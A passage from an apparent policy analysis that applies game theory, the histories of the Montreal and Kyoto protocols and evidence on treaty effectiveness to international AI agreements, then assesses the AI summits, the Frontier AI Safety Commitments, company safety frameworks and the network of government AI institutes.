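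Grades also depended on timing. Before anyone had contributed, players gave good grades for high pledges, and the average grade was 2.1. Once they could see actual contributions, the average worsened to 3.6, and players who had pledged a lot received worse grades than those who contributed the same amount but had pledged less. A forum that reviews only its members' plans would probably be too generous.

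Free riders greatly reduced their groups' contributions. Across the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips, only one player contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had between one and two such players on average. Other players saw this and contributed less in the second stage. High pledges were necessary for success but didn't guarantee it, since they were also common in groups that later contributed little.

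Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that the review process did harm. They recommended keeping it and adding other measures, which seems right for AI too. A review takes little effort, but it is unlikely to restrain a government that expects a large advantage from breaking its promise.

### What students can show about states

The experiments are good at isolating causes because researchers can set the payoffs, change one rule and randomly assign people to each version, which nobody can do with governments. If pledges work in one version and fail in another, the rule change is the likely reason.

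The size of an effect in these games is much less likely to carry over to governments. A student risks about €20 and finishes within a couple of hours, while a government may risk its economy or security and has years to prepare, consult experts and look for ways around an agreement. Most of the games also treat players as equals, whereas a few states have most of the world's AI chips.

Cooperation is also easier to judge in the laboratory. Barrett and Dannenberg's players saw exactly how many chips each person had contributed. In the Paris negotiations, some countries pledged to limit total emissions, others to limit emissions per unit of output, and others to keep emissions below a forecast, so it was hard to tell whose pledge demanded more. AI safety pledges are also hard to compare, because two companies that each promise "rigorous testing" may mean different things.

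Negotiators also answer to the people they represent. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) described games with 18 players divided into six "countries" of three. In results published a year later, Milinski and colleagues reported that when countries elected representatives to play for them, they tended to choose selfish ones. These representatives contributed less than their share, and fairer players made up almost all of the difference to save the group. Everyone gained, but the selfish representatives and their voters gained most. Elections could therefore make governments tougher bargainers than the average citizen, though agreement might still be possible.

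### A treaty that enforces itself

A treaty that no outside authority can enforce has to give states a reason to stay in it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked how many states would join such a treaty and keep to it.

Suppose there are 20 identical states. Acting costs a state 5 and gives a benefit of 2 to every state, including itself. A state that acts alone loses 3, so none does. If *k* states agree to act together, each member gets

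$$2k - 5$$

and each outsider gets 2*k*, because it enjoys the benefits without paying. Acting is worthwhile for the members as a group only if 2*k* is at least 5. Two members would each lose 1, so they need at least three.

| Number of members | What each member gets | What a member gets if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0, because the other two stop |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 18 |
| 20 | 35 | 38 |

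If a treaty has three members, none of them wants to leave. If one did, the other two would no longer gain from acting, so the treaty would collapse and the state that left would get nothing. No outsider wants to join either, because its payoff would fall from 6 to 3. If the treaty has four or more members, any one of them can leave, stop acting and still benefit from what the others do.

The stable treaty therefore has three members, who gain 1 each, while the 17 outsiders gain 6 each, for a total of 105. If all 20 states acted, each would gain 35, for a total of 700.

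The members could threaten to stop if anyone left. If the states believed this, all 20 would stay, because leaving would reduce a state's gain from 35 to zero. But once one state had left, the other 19 would each give up 33 by carrying out the threat, so the state that left could reasonably expect them to continue.

In general, if acting costs *c* and gives each state *b*, the stable treaty has *k* members, where *k* is the smallest number for which *bk* is at least *c*. Barrett (1998) noted in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 can be few enough for others. But large treaties tend to be stable when there is little to gain. If each action gave every state only 0.26 instead of 2, all 20 would have to sign, since 19 × 0.26 is less than the cost of 5, and each would gain just 0.2. A long list of signatories may therefore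 mean that a treaty requires very little. Barrett (1994) used two models, one of them a repeated game, and concluded from both that treaties can improve little on what states would do anyway when many countries share the resource.

The result depends on strong assumptions: the states are identical, the treaty can change only who acts, and states that leave expect the others to carry on. Osmani and Tol point out that this kind of model can't explain treaties with very high membership, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

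### How Montreal changed the payoffs and Kyoto didn't

In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join. Barrett and Dannenberg explained in their 2012 paper that each country will want to join if it expects the others to join and would lose more from the trade restrictions than it would gain by free riding.

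The 20-state example shows how this works. Suppose that trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.3 for every member of the treaty. If *m* other states have joined, a state gets 2(*m* + 1) − 5 by joining and 2*m* − 0.3*m* by staying out. It does better by joining if

$$0.3m > 3, \quad \text{or} \quad m > 10$$

The restrictions turn a cooperation problem into a coordination problem with a tipping point. Once more than ten others are members, each remaining state wants to join. With 19 others in, for example, a state gets 35 by joining and 32.3 by staying out. If fewer than ten have joined, each state would rather stay out, and the treaty loses members.

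A treaty can help members get past the tipping point by taking effect only once enough of them have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol first needed at least 11 ratifications from countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

Poorer countries needed more help. Suppose acting costs one of the 20 states 9 instead of 5. Even if all the others have joined, it gets 31 by joining and 32.3 by staying out. If the others pay it 2, it gets 33 and joins. The others gain far more than they pay, because its participation is worth 2 to each of the 19, or 38 in total. In 1990, the Montreal Protocol's members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. They also gave those countries more time to comply.

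Industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate for approval, and Canada later withdrew.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to make cuts | All members, with later deadlines for poorer countries | Industrialised members |
| Cost of staying out | Lost trade with members | None under the treaty |
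| Help for poorer countries | A fund for their extra costs | Income from selling emission credits |
| Penalty for missing a target | Possible loss of trading rights and funding | Deeper cuts in the next period, which a country could avoid by leaving |

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, had 197 member countries (Chemnick, 2022, *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*). The United Nations projects that the ozone layer will recover to its 1980 condition by the middle of this century (ECO Magazine, *Montreal Protocol Emerges as a Powerful Climate Treaty*). Ozone-depleting CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and Andersen, Rockström and colleagues credit the treaty with delaying climate tipping points (2025, *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*). The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs turned out to warm the climate too.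 In 2016 the treaty's members extended it to cover them (Du Toit, 2023, *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*).

The Kyoto Protocol had less effect, even though its members kept their promises. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that fully participated met their targets for 2008 to 2012, nine of them by using emissions credits. But emissions in Russia and Ukraine had already collapsed along with Soviet industry, so their targets required no effort. Global emissions kept rising, mostly in countries that had no limits under the protocol.

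The Montreal Protocol had advantages that its designers could not have created. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes soon became available. The US government also expected Americans to gain far more from fewer skin cancers than a phase-out would cost them, even if the United States acted alone. That made the countries involved already a "privileged" group in Olson's terms. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries were reducing CFCs voluntarily before the treaty required it. The treaty's trade restrictions and fund probably mattered most for countries with less reason of their own to act.

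The threat of trade restrictions was also believable, because members wanted the restrictions anyway to stop CFC factories from moving abroad. For other public goods, restricting trade may hurt members too much for the threat to be believable. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) found that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination problem in which states may settle on the worse outcome. In its experiments, the link could help or hurt, depending on how much players stood to gain from trade compared with the public good.

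Technical standards, like trade sanctions, can change the payoffs. Under the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships, countries set equipment standards for oil tankers. A tanker is more useful if it can enter more ports, so each country that adopted the standards gave shipowners elsewhere another reason to meet them. A technical standard for AI could spread in the same way if large markets bought only from developers that complied.

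After Kyoto, governments turned to the weaker Paris approach of pledges and reviews. The Paris Agreement sets no penalty for countries that stay out. The United States' withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*.

### What 224 evaluations of treaties found

Montreal and Kyoto are only two treaties, and people often choose them because they contrast so clearly. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tried to assess treaties in general in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Over ten years, they searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries, 82 of which gave enough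 detail for the team to combine their results statistically. Together they covered 53 treaties, Poirier says in the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?*

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no significant benefit, and some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them.

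Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature of a treaty's design associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. This fits the pledge-and-review experiment, in which players could see and criticise free riders but not penalise them. Transparency can still help, since nobody can penalise a violation they don't know about.

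Treaties that came out of smaller negotiations tended to have larger effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text to win over each additional country. Researchers also found larger effects when they measured a treaty's impact from its signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation itself may change behaviour, through personal contacts, public attention and a sense of what other governments expect. If so, a summit could have some effect without producing binding law. But governments may also sign treaties when they are already changing their policies, in which case signing does not cause the change.

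The result on enforcement has the same problem, because states may accept penalties only when they expect to comply anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued similarly in 1996 that high compliance can simply mean that a treaty requires little. If states plan to break a treaty, adding sanctions might just lead them to reject it.

The evidence also covers only a small share of treaties. There are over 250,000, and the 53 in the analysis are the ones that researchers chose to evaluate quantitatively. To compare outcomes as different as trade and child labour, the team converted them to a common statistical scale, which makes it hard to say how large any effect was in practice. The team reduced the risk of picking convenient comparisons afterwards by publishing a plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which listed policy area, enforcement and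 the number of countries among the comparisons they would make.

Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there isn't one. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues found that most tests in political science are too weak to detect the effects they look for. Only about 18% of studies had at least an even chance of detecting a real effect, whereas experts had guessed 66%. Averages can also hide large successes such as Montreal's. The synthesis is therefore a good reason to doubt that a new AI treaty without penalties would work, but it can't rule it out. Most AI frameworks are weaker still, because they aren't treaties.

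### Can anyone check compliance with an AI agreement?

Scientists can detect CFCs in the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen unexpectedly since 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China and later saw emissions fall again. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace, but it needs a lot of equipment.

Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A chip that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and does useful work 40% of the time, would perform about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 90 days. The number of chips needed to reach the limit in that time is

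$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 32{,}000$$

where 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> is the number of seconds in 90 days. That many chips cost a great deal, come from a small number of manufacturers and use tens of megawatts of electricity. Inspectors could therefore start with sales records, satellite images and power supplies. Harder questions come next, because they would also need to know what the chips were doing without learning a developer's secrets.

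In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI development and deployment. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But they found that many of the technologies didn't exist yet or hadn't been seriously tested, and they warned that the methods would need safeguards against abuse.

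Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They concluded that, even assuming little trust between states, many possible agreements were verifiable without speculative advances in technology. The two assessments are compatible, since a method can rest on known science and still take years to build and test.

Whether a pledge changes what states do depends heavily on what they promise, because some promises are easier to verify than others. Verifying the size of a training run is easier than verifying that a developer tested the resulting model properly, which requires an inspector to judge how good the tests were and whether the developer reported all the results. A promise to stop certain research is even harder to verify. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that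 would limit training and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. They would verify the training limits by tracking chips, but a small team can test a new algorithm on equipment that inspectors would never notice.

Better algorithms let developers achieve the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power becomes less protective over time. An agreement would have to update its limits regularly, but lowering them brings many more data centres under inspection.

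Governments could start with promises that are easy to check and would harm nobody's security, as Bucknall and colleagues' comparison of areas for cooperation suggests. They could also test inspection methods on a few data centres before any treaty depends on them.

### Repetition and the speed of detection

States that expect to meet again can reward and punish each other in later rounds. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two AI powers, with 9 each for mutual restraint, 7 each if both race, and 10 for racing alone. Suppose that each state restrains until the other races, and then races forever. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be how much a state values the next round compared with this one. A state does at least as well by restraining when

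$$\frac{9}{1-\delta} \geq 10 + \frac{7\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The left side is what a state gets from showing restraint in every round. The right side is what it gets from cheating successfully for one round and then being in a permanent race. Cooperation can last even if states don't care very much about the future.

Slow detection makes this harder. If a state can cheat for *d* rounds before the other notices, the condition becomes

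$$\delta^{d} \geq \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If cheating goes undetected for two rounds, *δ* must be at least 0.58, and if it goes undetected for five, *δ* must be at least 0.80. The sooner inspectors detect cheating, the less attractive it becomes, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms.

The value of *δ* also depends on whether there will be a next round. A state that expects to win the AI race permanently within a year has little reason to fear retaliation the year after. Repeated meetings may therefore work well at first and fail when a decisive lead seems close. Threatening to answer a violation with a permanent race is also hard to believe, as is threatening to abandon a treaty, because both states would prefer to resume cooperating after one violation. Expecting a long relationship can also make states bargain harder over the terms of an agreement, which delays it.

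### Six conditions to check

The evidence suggests six questions to ask about any forum or framework. An agreement on a common reporting format may need favorable answers to only the first and third, while a limit on frontier development would need favorable answers to nearly all six.

1. **The type of problem.** Would each government want to keep this promise if it were sure that the others would keep theirs? The answer may differ from one commitment to the next.
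2. **A known threshold.** Do the parties agree, within a narrow range, on where the danger begins? A limit such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations makes violations easy to define, but it can't create the strong incentive that Barrett and Dannenberg's players had at 150 chips.
3. **The necessary participants.** Which states or companies could defeat the purpose by staying out? If one of them is missing, a hundred other signatures may not help.
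4. **Observable compliance.** What would outsiders see if a member broke its promise, and how soon? "We will develop AI responsibly" fails this test, whereas "we will publish test results before releasing a model" passes most of it.
5. **Rewards or penalties.** Does a member lose more by cheating than it gains? The states that would have to impose a penalty also need a reason to do it, and any reward should stop if the member stops complying.
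6. **Repeated meetings.** Will the same parties meet again soon enough to respond to a violation, and will they discuss what each has done since last time? A series that changes its host, guests and subject every year may give them little chance to do so.

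## What have the AI summits produced since 2023?

Governments held four international summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, and Switzerland will host a fifth in June 2027. The summits produced a scientific report, safety promises by AI companies and a network of government institutes that test AI models. All three have existed long enough for outsiders to ask who uses them and whether they would have been created without the summits.

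### From safety to investment

| Summit | Hosts | Signed the main declaration | Major participants that didn't sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | France and India | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, Britain |
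| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 86 countries and two organisations at first | None |

The British government invited 27 other countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park, as Velasco, Martinet and colleagues recount in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025). On the first day, ministers from every delegation, including those from the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders, without China, agreed on a statement about government testing of new models.

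South Korea and Britain organised the second summit six months later, with much the same guests. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Ministers also agreed to work out, before the next summit, at what point a model's risks would become severe. A common threshold could have been the most useful result of the series, since the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments kept their pledges when they knew where the danger began. But the next host had other priorities, and the Paris statement contains no threshold.

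France expected more than 90 countries at the Paris summit and added subjects such as culture and the future of work to the agenda. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. China signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

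The summit series began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI, and the New Delhi summit drew hundreds of thousands of people (TIME, 2026). Its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) covers access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. It has a short passage on secure and trustworthy AI, but the words "safety" and "risk" don't appear, and "voluntary" appears ten times. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration contains no concrete commitments.

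Companies promised in New Delhi to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test their models better in underrepresented languages, as Nolan reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The second promise has some value for safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili, but neither promise would require a company to hold back a model.

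India's technology minister said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years, and the conglomerate Reliance and its telecoms arm pledged $110 billion over seven years. That is a very large private benefit for a summit host, whether or not the summit made anyone safer.

The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the declarations focused less and less on the dangers of AI. Barrett's treaty models predict something similar, because countries can easily sign a text that requires little of them. The United States signed in New Delhi, a year after refusing to sign in Paris, but it probably hadn't become more supportive of global governance. Nolan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech.

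The change of subject answered a fair complaint from many developing countries that others were setting the priorities. New Delhi was also the first summit in the series held in the Global South. The hosts could have added access and development to the agenda without dropping catastrophic risk, but the declaration suggests that they mostly replaced it.

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments commissioned a report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, on what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition before Paris, and the second in February 2026, about two weeks before New Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report assesses evidence but does not make policy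 recommendations.

Like the Singapore Consensus, the report is free to read. Without a summit, researchers would have reviewed much of the same literature, but probably without advisers from rival governments or a schedule that put the results in front of ministers. The summits therefore likely made a real difference here, though it may shrink now that the United Nations has its own scientific panel.

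The committee that drafted the first Singapore Consensus drew on the report, which is good evidence that researchers use it. It is harder to show that governments do. An official who read it and decided against weakening a rule, for example, would leave no public record. The New Delhi declaration is a small test, since governments had the new edition when they negotiated it. In the declaration, they "take note" of a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful AI projects and several other initiatives, but they don't mention the report, which the first summit in the series had commissioned.

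### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish, before the Paris summit, a framework for managing severe risks from their models. Each framework had to explain how the company would assess those risks, what level it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model's risks approached that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The commitments contain no penalty for breaking them.

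Velasco and colleagues describe this as the first global agreement among advanced AI companies from so many regions, including China. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks which companies have published safety frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 frameworks, and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies without one.

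| What the signatory published | Companies (later signatories in italics) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, *Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, *Nvidia*, OpenAI, xAI | 12 |
| A document about something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) | 2 |
| Nothing | *01.AI*, Inflection AI, *Minimax*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

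More recent evidence covers only some of the six. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires companies to give a framework to the European AI Office. It may therefore have a framework that only regulators can read, which would be a club good instead of the public good it promised in Seoul.

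**Would the companies have published anyway?** METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released detailed policies before they signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. Google DeepMind published its policy four days before the Seoul summit, so the approaching meeting may have led the company to publish sooner.

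The other nine companies published after Seoul. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so within about a week of one another in early February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. The deadline probably influenced their timing.

Laws would have forced some of these companies to write a framework eventually. European obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. For companies that both laws cover, the Paris deadline may have brought frameworks forward by only six to eleven months. But the summits may also have influenced the laws. Velasco and colleagues say that the European code built on the summit commitments, and legislators had little basis for calling frameworks impractical once a dozen companies had published them. The summits probably mattered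 most for companies such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, which had less reason to prepare for a Californian law.

### How good the frameworks are

All 12 frameworks describe safeguards for deploying a model, and 11 describe how the company protects its model weights. METR counts only eight that set conditions for halting development. So fewer than half of the 20 signatories have explained when they would stop, although all 20 promised to stop if they couldn't control the risk.

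*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Because the criteria are demanding for a young industry, the researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best competitor on each criterion, which was 54%. A company with the median score could therefore make up much of its shortfall by adopting practices that at least one other company already uses.

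The frameworks are weakest in the parts that would bind a company. Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept. Many companies write that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, so outsiders cannot tell when a company is obliged to act. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own rules. Hardly any have a process for finding dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

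Stelling and colleagues judged only the documents, and a company can be more or less careful than its framework suggests. xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. xAI had also removed specific capability thresholds that appeared in an earlier draft of the framework, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. SaferAI, the nonprofit that produced the ratings, also helped write G42's framework, which ranked third.

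The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for its 2026 index. The panel looked at more than the documents, and its grades for safety frameworks can be compared with SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Signed the commitments | Published a framework | SaferAI score, 2025 | Panel's grade for safety frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
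| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Not scored | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Not scored | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not scored | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Not scored | F |

Of the companies in the last four rows, two signed but didn't publish, and two never signed. Each pair received one D− and one F. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that signing alone goes with a better grade.

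### The retreat from promises to pause

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. Some now say that whether they pause would depend on what competitors do. The reviewers believe these changes have "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The retreat is what one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. The pledges were easiest to make in 2023 and 2024, when the companies thought the red lines were further away.

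A conditional promise can still be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI say they endorse the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. If they mean it, they face a coordination problem, which talks can help to solve. But the Future of Life Institute points out that neither company has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, and neither has offered to go first. A summit would be a natural place to work out those terms, but none of the four attempted it.

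Unlike the Seoul commitments, California's law penalizes companies that violate their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing power. The fines could also backfire, because a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would legally count as a violation.

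### A comparison with the White House commitments

Companies had made a similar set of promises to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators covering the eight commitments, using what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. Some of those 11 may have defences they don't disclose, since publishing the details could help thieves.

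The 54% average and SaferAI's median of 18% measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave credit for public evidence that a company had done what it promised, and some of the promises were vague. Stelling and colleagues compared written policies with the practices of much older industries. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that companies took their White House promises more seriously than their Seoul ones.

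Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business and allow the public to check them. For instance, they suggest that companies report after six months on what they did for each promise and whether it led them to change anything. By this standard the Seoul commitments were an improvement. They required a specific document by a set date, so METR can list the companies that failed to deliver. The promise to stop developing an uncontrollable model can't be checked this way, because each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it.

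### The safety institutes and their network

Britain announced the first AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own in the same week. Velasco and colleagues count both among the summits' early achievements. Britain would probably have had something like an institute without the summit, since it had set up a taskforce on advanced AI some months earlier.

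The summits did more to create the network that connects the institutes. Governments declared in Seoul that they intended to cooperate on safety science, and launched the network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026); China is not a member.

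The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Subject | Design |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A pilot test of one model | Members ran tests on two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared how differences in method affected the results |
| February 2025 | Safety in different languages, and cybersecurity | In the language tests, members compared an AI system's verdicts on a model's answers with those of human reviewers |
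| July 2025 | AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own | Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and Britain led tests for cybersecurity |

Testing in several languages is a summation good, so it suits a network well. In the fraud and leakage tests, two models acted as agents and two others judged their behaviour. Humans then reviewed the same material.

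The institutes were mainly trying to learn how to test models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), for example, recommends attaching several labels to a model's answer, since a single verdict can hide what went wrong. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) likewise treats the models' scores as secondary, because agent testing is so new. These exercises therefore can't show that any model became safer, though they could make later tests more reliable.

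Momentum seems to have slowed after that. The United States didn't take part in the third exercise, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published exercise after it. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025 the network also dropped "Safety", becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

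The network's new name does not necessarily make its work worse, and its narrower focus on measurement may have helped to keep the United States involved. CAISI hosted the December meeting, where members reached a preliminary consensus on good practice in automated testing. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which defines common terms and advises on how to run an evaluation, track its results and find errors in it.

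Any government or developer can use this document for free, and ten separate institutes would probably not have agreed on one without a network. Like a common format for incident reports, it also helps with a coordination problem. By contrast, Britain and Singapore built the Inspect and Moonshot software for their own purposes. The network's members can tell one another how to find a dangerous capability, but the network cannot stop a company from releasing a model that has one.

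### Proposals to repair the series

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues judged the first two summits a success. They argued that the series had found a gap left by other forums, met regularly without a formal organisation, and pushed governments and companies to act. They also thought the summits had strengthened the position of safety teams inside AI companies, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. Some contributors had a stake in the verdict, including Bengio, who is a co-author, and officials who had organised earlier summits and took part in the workshop behind the memo.

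They worried that the focus would drift, because each host chose its own agenda and guests. Their main proposals were these:

- A small core team would stay in place from one summit to the next and keep the records, while each host added its own staff.
- The previous, current and next hosts would plan together and follow a roadmap covering several years.
- Countries would bid to host, with the choice rotating among regions and falling two years in advance.
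- Summits would take place every year, with smaller meetings of ministers and technical experts in between to check progress on earlier promises.

They also wanted a separate track for the most advanced AI, but stopped short of proposing a permanent, independent secretariat. Setting one up would take money and long negotiations, and some countries might not trust the organisation that housed it. China, for instance, isn't a member of the OECD, which could otherwise house it. A rigid structure might also put off heads of government, who give a summit their time partly because they can shape it. This is the joint-product problem again, since the freedom that attracts hosts also lets them change the summit's focus.

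Later assessments are much harsher. Nolan called the New Delhi summit "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and some of the policymakers she quotes thought it felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told her that people in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control, but that these never reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful. He considered any commitments a good sign and wanted them to lead to binding agreements.

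The critics are more convincing about Paris and New Delhi, while Velasco and colleagues have a good case for Seoul. The two camps overlap, since Robert Trager and Zeng Yi co-wrote the favourable memo and also sat on the panel that gave the companies poor grades in 2026. The early summits got companies to write frameworks, but the later ones did little to ensure that the frameworks were good or that the companies followed them.

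A core team and interim meetings would help with part of this. Staff who worked across several summits could have told ministers in New Delhi which companies had missed the Paris deadline. Nonprofits have done that work instead, and ministers can ignore them. But none of these proposals would add consequences for breaking a promise, so they would help most with commitments that companies and governments already have some reason to keep.

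The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape it. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) puts the expected cost at nearly six million Swiss francs and reports that sponsors are to have no influence. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), and Switzerland plans to work with the Emirates. Velasco and colleagues recommended a similar approach, in which hosts are chosen early and cooperate.

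The gaps between summits have grown from about six months to nine, twelve and now sixteen, while AI has been advancing faster. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has issued five versions of its framework since February 2026, all between two summits. Switzerland plans preparatory events open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society, but its August 2026 announcement doesn't mention a review of the Seoul commitments. Such a review would take little extra work, because METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have already collected most of the evidence.

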